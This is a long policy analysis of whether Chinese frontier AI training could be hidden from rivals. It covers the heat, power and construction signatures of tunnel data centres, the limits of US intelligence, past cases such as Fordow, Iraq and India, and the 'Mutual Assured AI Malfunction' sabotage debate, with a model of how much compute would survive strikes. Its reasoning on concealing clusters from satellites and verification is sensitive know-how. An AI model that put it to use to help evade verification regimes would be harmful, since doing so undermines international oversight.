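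Servers inside a hill are hidden from satellites, but the hill can't absorb their heat for long. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site with 100 MW of IT power has to get rid of at least 100 MW of heat day and night. Cooling equipment and other overheads would add perhaps 10 to 40%.

If air carries the heat away and warms by 10°C on its way through the tunnels, the flow it needs is:

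100,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.2 kilojoules per cubic metre per °C × 10°C) ≈ 8,300 cubic metres per second

Removing 100 MW of heat through Tencent's five entrances would require air to move at about 15 metres per second, close to a gale, if the entrances are as wide as they are high and half their area is for intake and half for exhaust. Removing 14 MW would require only a light breeze. A 100 MW site in the same hill would need many more openings or some other way to remove heat.

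| Where the heat goes | What 100 MW requires | What may be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Air, warmed by 10°C | 8,300 cubic metres per second | Large vents or rows of fans, with warm exhaust |
| Evaporating water | About 3,500 tonnes a day | Cooling towers, a water supply and vapour in cold weather |
| A river or lake, warmed by 10°C | 2.4 cubic metres per second | An intake, an outlet and perhaps a warm plume |
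| Surrounding rock, warmed by 10°C | About 390,000 cubic metres per day | Nothing at first |

The surrounding rock could absorb the site's heat only briefly, even though it seems the best place to hide it. Absorbing a year's heat would mean warming a cube of rock more than 500 metres on each side, but rock conducts heat so slowly that most of the heat would stay close to the tunnels.

Heat is much harder to detect in the open sea. Teague and colleagues estimate that, in a current of 0.17 metres per second, a 200 MW underwater cluster would warm the surface above it by no more than 0.3°C, which is hard to distinguish from natural variation. A 150 MW cluster in a calm lake could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

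On land, infrared images could help find concealed data centres, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers them particularly promising for this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run constantly. For a tunnel, the heat to look for would be in the exhaust, since the hillside might not warm noticeably.

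### What else would show

A protected data centre needs a power supply as well as cooling. Huawei's surface data centres in Gui'an needed high-voltage substations, and the provincial government published environmental assessments for two of them, each rated at 220 kilovolts. These are Huawei Cloud's *贵安华为云数据中心高端园A4地块220kV变电站工程* (2024) and Huawei Cloud's *贵安华为云数据中心 AZ3 马场区域一期项目 220kV 变电站工程环境影响评价报告表* (2025). In the 2024 assessment, the engineering firm that wrote it certifies that the project information contains no state secrets. A military site would also need power, but its substation would probably not appear among these published assessments.

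An operator could avoid the public grid by generating power on site, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls concealment "relatively straightforward" in that case. But generators are also hard to hide at this scale. A gas-fired plant that turned half of its fuel's energy into electricity would give off about another 100 MW of heat, and it would need a pipeline or regular fuel deliveries.

Digging also leaves traces. Three hectares of tunnels with 15-metre ceilings would mean removing up to 450,000 cubic metres of rock, or tens of thousands of truckloads. Tencent removed less because it used existing caves and divided the height into two floors. Teague and colleagues note that a state could disguise the work as mining or civil construction. Geophysical sensors can detect underground construction, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but commercial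 satellite images show only what happens on the surface.

Once running, the site would need at least a road for staff, spare parts and new servers. Traffic might be light. SHINE's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou* reports that the Qixing tunnels need no staff for day-to-day operation, so an analyst looking for parked cars, as Epoch AI did at Horinger, might see few. A large training cluster would need more frequent repairs than a data store, though.

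An operator would have great difficulty hiding the existence of a 100 MW site, but none of these signs would reveal its purpose. Vents, a substation and a road could also belong to a factory, a mine or a data center that stores chat messages.

### Hidden sites and hardened sites

Tencent's tunnels are built to withstand disasters and attacks, but they are hardly hidden. State television filmed the entrances during construction, Xinhua published an aerial photograph, and Vertiv, a supplier, advertised its work there in a case study. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using suppliers' statements to find undeclared data centres, because such sites need many specialised parts besides chips. Vertiv's case study shows what a supplier may reveal, even about a site it praises for concealment.

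Huawei also has a campus in Gui'an, built in a European style. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* describes a low, constant hum as the clue that the buildings are a data centre. Only the architecture disguises the site, which is widely known to be Huawei's.

A tenant in a plain building can be much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount because many Chinese sites are missing. For those above 0.1 MW, the range is 10,000 to 30,000. The 2,500 Blackwells that may have trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro would need only 5 or 6 MW. They would give off about a twentieth as much heat as the 100 MW example. A large factory or shopping centre could give off as much, so the operator wouldn't need a tunnel to hide the cluster.

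Companies also have more reason to harden a data store than a training cluster. The loss of WeChat users' data could be permanent, which would justify expensive gates and tunnels. A developer can keep copies of a partly trained model at several sites and resume training elsewhere if one site fails. The chips would be costly to replace, but a tunnel takes time to build and uses money that the developer could spend on more chips.

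### Is frontier training moving underground?

The known examples don't show such a move. Tencent built its tunnels years before the current competition over large models, and operators elsewhere have put ordinary data centres in a Norwegian mine and considered using Cold War bunkers. In 2018, Huawei planned a cave site near Tencent's, according to DatacenterDynamics. Huawei's largest data centre is now above ground in the same area. The company may have dropped the cave plan or built a separate site.

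The biggest new projects suggest that companies are not moving toward protected sites. VNET, Envision and DeepSeek have all chosen Ulanqab, which has open land and cheap power. These projects are commercial, though, so they are weak evidence of what the military might build.

Armed forces need computers in their protected command posts, so it would not be surprising if some Chinese bunkers contained AI chips for running finished models. The claim that they also hold frontier training clusters is speculation without evidence such as chip deliveries, a power supply of the right size or testimony from people who worked there. Even strong evidence that a bunker exists shows only that the military wanted a protected space.

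The lack of public evidence can't rule out such a cluster either, especially a small one. A 5 MW cluster in an existing bunker might add no new buildings and little visible cooling. A secret programme with 100,000 Ascend chips would need about 150 MW of power and a way to get rid of the heat.

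## What US intelligence may know that public analysts do not

Public analysts looking for a cluster inside a Chinese hillside must rely on commercial satellite images, online documents and what officials choose to say. From these sources, they have traced 6 to 7% of the AI compute that China controls to named sites on the mainland. The US government may be able to find the rest.

The US government has far more resources than public analysts. It requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By contrast, Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus rests on seven high-resolution images. A large budget doesn't prove that agencies have looked for Chinese AI chips, though, and the details of their spending are secret.

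### What a state can add

In general terms, a state's extra sources bear on the five questions about a site as follows:

| Question | Main public evidence | What a state can add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site exist? | Tenders, news reports, satellite images | More frequent images, radar, sensing of underground construction |
| Where is it? | Addresses in documents, searches of images | Intercepted communications, human sources |
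| How much AI compute does it hold? | Cooling equipment and a guess about the chips | Thermal images, electricity data, shipping and purchase records |
| Who owns and rents the chips? | Company filings, leaks, speculation | Contracts, messages, insiders, export-licence applications |
| Does anyone use it for frontier training? | Companies' general descriptions | Insiders, intercepted communications |

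More frequent images help most while a site is under construction. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its owner, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. Images from the weeks before the roof goes on can show where the rows of racks will go. A public analyst may have no image from those weeks, since recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each and clouds spoil some of them. Radar satellites can take images through clouds and at night.

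States have less of an advantage once a data centre is finished. Teague and colleagues think a large underwater data centre could run completely undetected. They expect a state to have a much better chance of finding one during construction if it uses optical and radar satellites to watch the ships that lay power cables and the yards that build the vessels. They also urge intelligence agencies to research ways of detecting such sites, which suggests they know of no reliable method for finding finished ones.

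Geophysical sensors can detect digging, but *How to Catch a GPU* describes such specialised sensing as a way to confirm a suspected site, not to search for an unknown one.

Public analysts are catching up in thermal imaging. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a commercial satellite that can record heat in 3.5-metre pixels. That is probably sharp enough to show which part of a campus is warm, though analysts can't tell from a warm roof what the chips under it are doing.

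Electricity data would be more useful for measuring a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions espionage as a way to get data from a country's power grid. Monthly readings for a single building would replace rough estimates of power use based on its cooling fans, and would show whether the halls were filling up. The type of chip would still be uncertain. Shipping records and intercepted orders could help with Nvidia chips, which have to cross a border, but Huawei's chips can go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre without leaving any record abroad.

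Through signals intelligence, the interception of communications, agencies can in principle look for network traffic typical of a large training run. This would work best on a run spread over several cities, because when all the chips are on one campus, most of the traffic never leaves it. Agencies may therefore learn more about a training run from ordinary messages between engineers, suppliers and landlords than from its data traffic.

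### What officials have revealed

The most detailed public account of US intelligence on China's chip supply is about Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, a New York Times investigation by Swan, Haberman and colleagues, reports that she was under US surveillance. People briefed on the classified findings said officials had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing and had told President Trump about a year before the article appeared. Alice Huang did not respond to requests for comment, and the Chinese government rejects the allegation.

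If the account is right, US agencies knew something important about a major buyer of Nvidia chips at least a year before the public did. Megaspeed rents computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so watching its executives could reveal who uses which chips. But the article reports only that investigators suspect some of Megaspeed's chips reached China. A Commerce Department official visited its Malaysian data centre in late 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Nearly two years later, neither the visit nor the surveillance had led to a public answer about where the chips went.

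Some of the evidence was available to public analysts. Trade records from a commercial database show that Megaspeed's sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion worth of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. But a public analyst could not have found out what an executive was telling her contacts.

Officials from several governments also say that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, created a team that reports directly to him and helps companies smuggle advanced chips (Buckley and Barnes, *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*). They probably learned of this reporting line from human sources or intercepted communications, though Chen has also published articles about his aims. The article does not identify any building that houses chips.

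American officials have linked two developers to both a type of chip and a place, DeepSeek to Inner Mongolia and Moonshot to Thailand. They published no evidence for either claim. If they were right, they knew more than any public analyst about who was training models and where. Officials have done worse with totals. Two from the Biden administration estimated that China had 25,000 restricted chips, which is probably far too low. This difference is what one would expect from agencies that follow particular people and companies, but three statements are too few to establish a pattern.

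Most official statements are less specific. They mainly concern China's ambitions, which the US government could know without knowing where China's chips are. In February 2026 Joshua Rudd, the nominee to head the National Security Agency, agreed in a written answer that China was "aggressively seeking to acquire advanced AI chips" for weapons development, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *In Responses to Warren, Trump CYBERCOM and NSA Nominee Warns About China* (2026). In their public threat assessment for 2025, the intelligence agencies said that China wanted to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that AI was a major theme of the 2026 assessment.

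Testimony to Congress often relies on the same numbers that outsiders use. When Feith (2026) told senators that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States that year, he cited the Institute for Progress. The government may still have its own figures, but a witness at an open hearing can't quote a classified estimate.

### Does Washington have a better total?

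ChinaTalk's Zakaria hopes that the US government "secretly maintains a credible estimate" of China's compute, but he doubts that it can know how Chinese companies use rented chips unless cloud providers identify their customers. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would tell him. He has no inside knowledge of what the agencies know, but rented chips are the least certain part of his own estimate, and satellite imagery would not help count them.

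The government has since gained some of the records he wanted. The export rule of November 2026 will require data centre operators abroad to name their large Chinese customers in licence applications. ByteDance and Alibaba had already disclosed their plans for Southeast Asia in the same way.

China's AI compute does not appear to have been a priority in Congress's published documents. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 has eleven sections on AI. Most concern the agencies' own use of AI or the security of American models, and none requires an estimate of how much compute China has. By contrast, the Senate Intelligence Committee asks for a report on how well agencies collect intelligence about China's activities near the Moon, with a plan for improvement and five years of costs. The bill also has a classified annex, which may contain a similar request about AI.

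One section of the bill does deal with the movement of chips. The committee says it is "unaware of any formal mechanism" that ensures the president and Congress receive a full security assessment before the government approves a major AI export. Officials approving a shipment therefore might not know where an earlier one ended up, even if an intelligence agency did. The bill would require an assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a licence, and it would have to explain how intelligence agencies would check that the buyer was complying with the licence's terms.

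The House bill is no more informative. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) says it has "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". The bill increases funding for intelligence agencies to use advanced AI models, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) found no specific amounts in the unclassified text. Analysts could use these models to search images and documents for Chinese data centres, but that isn't the funding's stated purpose.

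Other measures concern how agencies share and report what they know. The text of the 2026 intelligence act posted by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) has a section on a strategy for sharing intelligence about critical and emerging technologies. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals for the annual defence bill, includes one to add China's progress toward artificial general intelligence to the Pentagon's yearly report on the Chinese military. This suggests that the report does not yet cover the subject well.

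The Senate committee complains that commercial satellite images get too little funding and that what one agency buys doesn't match what another needs, which has left gaps in basic coverage. The House bill could leave public analysts with fewer images, because it would enforce limits on what imaging companies with US government contracts may release. Epoch AI might not lose its main supplier, because it has used images from Airbus, a European company.

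### Fordow, China's missile silos and two failures

Past searches for secret weapons sites show that a government can know about a site years before the public does, and that it can also be badly wrong. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant in tunnels near Qom, later known as Fordow. American officials told reporters at a White House briefing that day that they had known about the site for several years. They said they had waited to disclose it because the tunnels could have had several uses early in construction, and they wanted to be sure of the purpose.

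That November, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that commercial satellite images showed construction at the site as early as 2002. The images were available, but outsiders didn't know what the tunnels were for. Similarly, public archives could contain images of a building that houses a hidden training cluster, while only a few people know what the building is for.

Public researchers had much more success finding China's missile silos in 2021. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute identified 119 apparent silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu. Weeks later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen reported a second field near Hami, the Xinjiang city that also administers the Yiwu computing zone. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, responded that the public had discovered what the command had "been saying all along". This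 suggests the military already knew about the silos, but doesn't prove it knew about each field.

The silos were easy to recognise because builders had covered many of them with large domes and arranged them in a regular grid. Their purpose was also fairly clear, which is rarely true of a data centre. But the images couldn't show how many of the silos would hold missiles, just as images of a data centre can't show how many racks hold chips.

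In a more recent claim about China, the Senate committee's report says that the country has held annual nuclear-weapons-related tests at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang, while taking steps to hide them from the international monitoring system. The report mentions only one detection by that system, in June 2020. If the claim is right, US agencies must have learned about the other tests in some other way, but the committee doesn't say how.

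US officials have a good reason to keep quiet about how they locate Chinese chips, since publishing the evidence could help a developer hide the next cluster. In 1995, American satellites saw India preparing for a nuclear test, and US officials used that knowledge to press India to stop. Indian engineers learned from the confrontation what the satellites could see, and they hid their work better at the same site in 1998. The tests that May took US intelligence by surprise. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, also blamed an assumption that India's new government would behave as Americans would.

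In Iraq the agencies made the opposite mistake. Their October 2002 estimate said the country had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons before the war. Analysts had interpreted certain tanker trucks at suspected chemical sites as a sign of weapons work, and thought activity was increasing. The commission found that satellites had been photographing those sites more often, which could make activity appear to rise.

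Analysts could easily make the same error with AI. If an agency starts photographing a Chinese campus every day, it will see more deliveries, more parked cars and more turning fans, whether or not activity there has changed. An analyst who expects to find secret training may then mistake an ordinary cloud data centre for a secret training site.

We can't estimate from these cases how often secret sources succeed, because governments don't announce most of what they find, while failures such as India and Iraq become public because events expose them. In both the Fordow and Iraq cases, though, a site's purpose was much harder to establish than its existence.

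### Can a very large AI project stay secret?

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that large AI data centres can't be kept secret. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had about 3,000 workers from several organisations in July 2025, and vetting them all would be hard. The cooling equipment for a site of that size is also too large to hide from satellites. Epoch AI therefore thinks comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is misleading.

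Larger training runs would be even harder to keep secret. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest run could need about 2.5 million H100e within two years. That much computing power would draw about 2 gigawatts at the efficiency of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, and over 5 at Horinger's. It would also be more than half of the AI compute China is estimated to control. Nobody could divert that much from its present users without companies, customers and suppliers noticing.

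The Manhattan Project may even support Epoch AI's view. The project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed out of the newspapers until 1945, but Soviet spies were passing its secrets to Moscow well before then. A rival government might likewise know about a Chinese project of similar size that public analysts had missed.

Epoch AI concedes that a visible building can still have a secret tenant and purpose. A government could hide a training run at a well-known cloud campus, where another busy hall would attract no attention.

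A hundred smaller sites of 10 MW each can together use as much power as a one-gigawatt campus. Each site's power company would see the load, but *How to Catch a GPU* points out that large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges also draw power around the clock, so the load alone doesn't identify an AI data centre. A state could also put chips in an existing factory with a big power supply, such as a steelworks. That would disguise the electricity use, though perhaps not the new cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that inspections, satellite images and public sources would work poorly against hidden sites with strong security.

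However, the same study notes that a very decentralised network would probably involve many accomplices. Splitting up a project to hide it from satellites may therefore give human sources and eavesdroppers more opportunities to detect it.

China almost certainly can't hide the existence of a gigawatt campus from the United States, and the publicity for Ulanqab suggests it has little wish to. But the run that produced DeepSeek's V4-Pro may have needed only 5 or 6 MW. As long as Chinese developers can train leading models on clusters of a few thousand chips, most of Epoch AI's argument doesn't apply to them, though it will if their training runs grow to hundreds of megawatts.

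### Which question secret sources probably narrow most

No public document settles this, but judging from the cases, secret sources probably help most with the fourth question, who owns the chips and who rents them. Public analysts can already establish that a large campus exists, where it is and roughly how much power it has, so a state has less to add there. These analysts are weakest on tenants. A tenancy produces contracts, payments and messages, and many people at the landlord, the supplier and the bank know about it. Intelligence agencies are good at collecting that kind of evidence, and the surveillance linked to Megaspeed suggests they have done so.

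US intelligence probably has the greatest advantage over public analysts in places such as Johor, where American suppliers, foreign banks and licence applications are involved. Its advantage is probably smaller when a Chinese company runs Huawei chips in its own building, because fewer records leave the country.

Knowing which company rents a data centre would help an agency work out what the chips are used for, but would not settle it, because a company such as ByteDance can use the same chips for training and inference. To know what was running in a particular week, the agency would need a well-placed insider or access to the company's communications. It might get that for one or two developers, but is very unlikely to get it for all of China's more than 500 AI computing centres.

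The original inference is therefore probably wrong about individual developers. The US government may well know which data halls DeepSeek or ByteDance rents, even if nobody outside it does. The inference is more plausible for the national total. No agency is likely to have tracked each of the thousands of small purchases and rentals that make up that total, so the government's count of China's chips may be no better than Zakaria's.

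## How sure a rival could be of finding and disabling Chinese training

An intelligence agency may know which data center halls a Chinese developer rents without knowing how many AI chips the country has. Whether that knowledge is enough depends on what the agency's government wants to do. The question now matters militarily because some strategists expect powerful states to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects.

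### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known case for this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) might be able to dominate its rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

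MAIM requires more information than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power deters attacks by threatening to retaliate, and it can carry out that threat without knowing everything its enemy is building. Under MAIM, a state has to act before a rival's project is finished, so it must know that the project exists, how far along it is and whether it can be stopped.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that rivals can already find and disable frontier AI training. Frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and most AI companies have lax security. A powerful state could also block the fragile supply chain for the best chips for months or years without knowing where any chip is, but installed chips would keep running.

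These claims fit a gigawatt campus much better than a cluster as small as the one behind DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Superintelligence would probably take far more compute than V4-Pro did, but nobody knows how much more.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It says a standoff based on such threats is stable only if each side can see and disrupt enough of the other's work. Chinese data centres are harder to track than American ones, because American counties put data-centre permits online and Chinese counties mostly don't.

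### Can rivals see enough?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold disputes the claim about visibility. He argues that governments would mainly watch chips, computing power and data centres, but a better algorithm could bring a developer much closer to superintelligence without changing any of these. He quotes a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise at DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. He also expects progress to come in bursts and in many places at once. Spying is also risky, because an agency that watches a rival for signs of danger can steal its technology too.

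A rival could raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that China is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. China does plan to connect its data centres nationally, which makes this mistake plausible. In his opposite example, American agencies miss a powerful new model design and do nothing.

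Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That may be true, but it doesn't solve the problem Arnold raised, because their deterrent still depends on rivals seeing each other's projects.

They also propose a trigger for sabotage, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that a recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are of months to years, which they consider plenty of time.

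Outsiders have needed months to learn much simpler things about Chinese computing. News of the OceanLight supercomputer's test took seven months to become public, and seven months after DeepSeek released V4, nobody has publicly confirmed where it was trained. Intelligence agencies may be faster. But a recursion, in which AI systems do AI research, would be hard to recognise even at a known site. The systems would be running inference, much as they do for ordinary users, and their experiments could look like ordinary training.

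### Would the threat work?

Any plan to stop AI development by force assumes that a successful attack would prevent the dangerous system from being built. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds this assumption in a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted the parties to an international moratorium to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If the developer can resume elsewhere, the attack only delays the system.

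Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state, because giving up a project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. The developer would have to divert money from research to protection, and its rivals could escalate gradually to show how seriously they took the matter. If the developer hardened its sites and refused all transparency, that would amply confirm its hostile intentions to its rivals.

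A foreign government that treated dispersed training or tunnels as proof of hostile intent could badly misjudge China. Chinese engineers spread training over several sites because large clusters of matching chips are scarce, and Tencent built its tunnels to protect stored data.

Better protection could also make a confrontation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack.

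Other critics question the premise. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford) and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) both examine the analogy with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage while the United States and China are only months apart. If a lead of a few months isn't decisive, delaying a rival by a few months also achieves little. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites MAIM as an example of hype about AI and deterrence.

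RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Their economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. More elaborate versions add repeated rounds, new weapons and pre-emptive strikes. The basic result depends on the assumed payoffs, and sabotage should be less worthwhile when the attacker can find only part of what it wants to disable.

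In August, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examined how artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at human level on a wide range of tasks, would affect the US-China rivalry. According to press coverage, its author thought Washington should consider strikes on data centres, even preventive ones, if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first. But American agencies would have the least time to find the right buildings if the breakthrough came as a surprise.

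Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it didn't have to work out who owned them.

### Three aims

A rival might want to delay one known project, to stop all frontier training in China for a time, or to be confident that no hidden effort survives. Each aim requires more knowledge than the one before.

To delay a single project, the rival needs to know where the project's main cluster is and that the developer is using it. The length of the delay depends on the developer's other chips. Suppose a developer loses its cluster halfway through a 60-day training run but has a day-old copy of the model elsewhere and a spare cluster half the size. The remaining 31 days of work would take 62 days on the smaller cluster, so the run would finish about a month late. A developer without a spare cluster would have to wait for new servers or use chips that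 are serving its users.

To stop Chinese training altogether, a rival would have to know about every cluster that could take over the work, including rented ones abroad. If there were ten such clusters and the rival had an independent 90% chance of finding each, it would have only a 35% chance of finding them all. Even with a 99% chance for each, it would have about a 10% chance of missing at least one. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a source inside a chip supplier might reveal several clusters at once, and a developer that is good at hiding one cluster is probably good at hiding others.

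Ruling out a hidden effort is even harder, because the rival can't tell from a list of known sites whether any are missing. The rival would have to know how many chips China has and account for nearly all of them.

### How much compute would be left

A simple model shows how close to complete the rival's knowledge has to be:

Remaining compute = total × (1 − share located × share of that disabled)

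"Located" here means the rival knows both where the chips are and what they are. If the rival had located 90% of Corvino's total of 2.8 million H100e and disabled all of those, China would still have 280,000 H100e.

How long a training run would take on them depends on its size. Assume 5 × 10²⁶ operations, with the chips achieving 35% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for an H100:

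5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (280,000 × 0.35 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.2 million seconds, or 60 days

A run ten times as large would take about 600 days. Both figures assume the developer can join all the remaining chips without losing speed, which nobody has shown at this scale.

Even the smaller of these runs needs about 400 million H100-hours, which is 30 to 57 times DePue's estimate for V4-Pro and more than Corvino's estimate for all Chinese training in a year. A run the size of V4-Pro would take the 280,000 chips one or two days.

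The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Usable compute (H100e) | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280,000 | 60 days |
| Total is 1.8 million | 180,000 | 93 days |
| Total is 6 million | 600,000 | 28 days |
| Rival has located 7% | 2.6 million | 6 days |
| Rival has located 50% | 1.4 million | 12 days |
| Rival has located 99% | 28,000 | 600 days |
| Rival disables 80% of what it has located | 784,000 | 21 days |
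| Developer can join half of the remainder | 140,000 | 120 days |
| Developer can join a tenth of the remainder | 28,000 | 600 days |
| Developer can join only 3,300 | 3,300 | 14 years |

The answer depends far more on the share located and the share that can be joined than on the total. The last row is the combined size of the nine clusters that Li and colleagues connected, the largest well-documented Chinese run of this kind. If China could join no more than that, the rival would have ended very large training runs for years, although 3,300 H100e could still train a model like V4-Pro in three to six months. But that run shows only what one group did with the chips it had, and a single surviving hall could hold far more than all nine clusters.

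China's total compute seems to matter little partly because the table holds the located share fixed. A rival would actually have a list of sites and would have to estimate their share of the total. If its list added up to 2.52 million H100e and it put China's total at 2.8 million, it would think it had located 90%, with 280,000 left to find. If the total were 10% higher, the remainder would double to 560,000. If the Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million is right, the remainder would be about 2.1 million, over seven times what the rival expected.

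So any error in the total produces an equal error in the remainder. In Corvino's method, lowering the assumed share of working chips from 20% to 19% adds about 147,000 H100e to the total, more than half of the remainder the rival had estimated. Even Epoch AI, which knows exactly which sites are in its database, can't estimate their share of the world's AI compute to within a factor of two.

The model also treats the missing chips as an average sample, but a developer that feared an attack would try to keep its best cluster among them. Corvino's whole pool of training chips is only 128,000 H100e, so a rival could disable 90% of China's AI compute, cut off hundreds of millions of chatbot users and still miss every chip in the pool. That pool could finish the 5 × 10²⁶ run in a little over four months.

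The rival would have to leave fewer than about 46,000 usable H100e to make such a run take more than a year. That means disabling more than 98% of them if the total is 2.8 million, or 99% if it is 4.6 million. Making a run the size of V4-Pro take that long would require disabling more than 99.9%.

China would shorten any pause in training by replacing the lost compute. Estimates of its total rose by 1.8 million H100e between April and October 2026. If only a third of that was new hardware, China was adding 100,000 H100e a month, enough to double the remaining 280,000 in under three months. An attack would probably interrupt imports and might damage chip factories, so the real pace would be slower. But China has many half-empty data halls with power and cooling, and companies could move chips from running chatbots to training within days.

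With good intelligence, a rival could be fairly confident of delaying one known project, but not of stopping all frontier training for a year. On present evidence, it has no way to be sure that nothing survived.

### What happened in Iraq and Iran

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest test of these judgements. On the eve of the Gulf War in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two Iraqi nuclear sites on its target list, according to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official American study. UN inspectors later found more than twenty sites involved in Iraq's nuclear weapons programme and described sixteen of them as main facilities.

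The coalition added targets during the war, but its planners had badly underestimated the size of Iraq's programme. They thought they knew the main sites, and they couldn't tell from their list how many they had missed. Inspectors found the rest because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in. They also had documents, defectors and months on the ground, none of which a foreign government could expect to have in China.

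In June 2025, Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear plants. This time the attackers knew the main sites well. The three that American forces hit, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, had all been under international inspection. The location of Iran's enriched uranium, which could be moved, was in doubt. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60% just before the attacks, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Inspectors then lost access and for months could not verify where it was.

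The United States hit every plant it had named as a target, but American assessments of how long this would delay the programme still ranged from a few months to about two years. Inspectors also knew less about the uranium than they had before the strikes.

The two cases support the model's main lesson, that the attacker's own list is a poor guide to what it has missed. But they differ from data centres in several ways, some of which favour the attacker. Unlike enriched uranium, which keeps its value in storage, chips are useless without power, cooling and a network. A surviving cluster of 46,000 H100s would need nearly 60 MW as soon as it started work, which someone might detect. A six-month delay could also matter more in AI, where a leading model can fall behind within a year.

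Other differences favour the defender. A trained model is a set of files that a company can copy to any city, and Chinese developers have already published many of their models. Chips are commercial goods with thousands of owners, whereas centrifuges belong to one state programme. The same campus may train a model and serve banks and hospitals, so an attack on it would harm far more civilians than the loss of an enrichment plant. China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran did not.

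### How secrecy can protect or provoke

Secrecy deters a government that needs to disable all Chinese training. If it expects 280,000 H100e to survive an attack, and can't rule out two million, it would be risking war for a pause of unknown length. Secrecy does much less to deter a government that would be satisfied with delaying a single project, because it wouldn't need to find every cluster.

Hiding a training run could protect it, but may also widen the attack if a government decides to strike anyway. China has 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips. A rival that knew one of them housed a dangerous project, but not which, would have about a 2% chance of hitting the right one if it attacked a single facility. To be sure, it would have to hit all 52, which Chinese leaders could hardly distinguish from the start of a general war.

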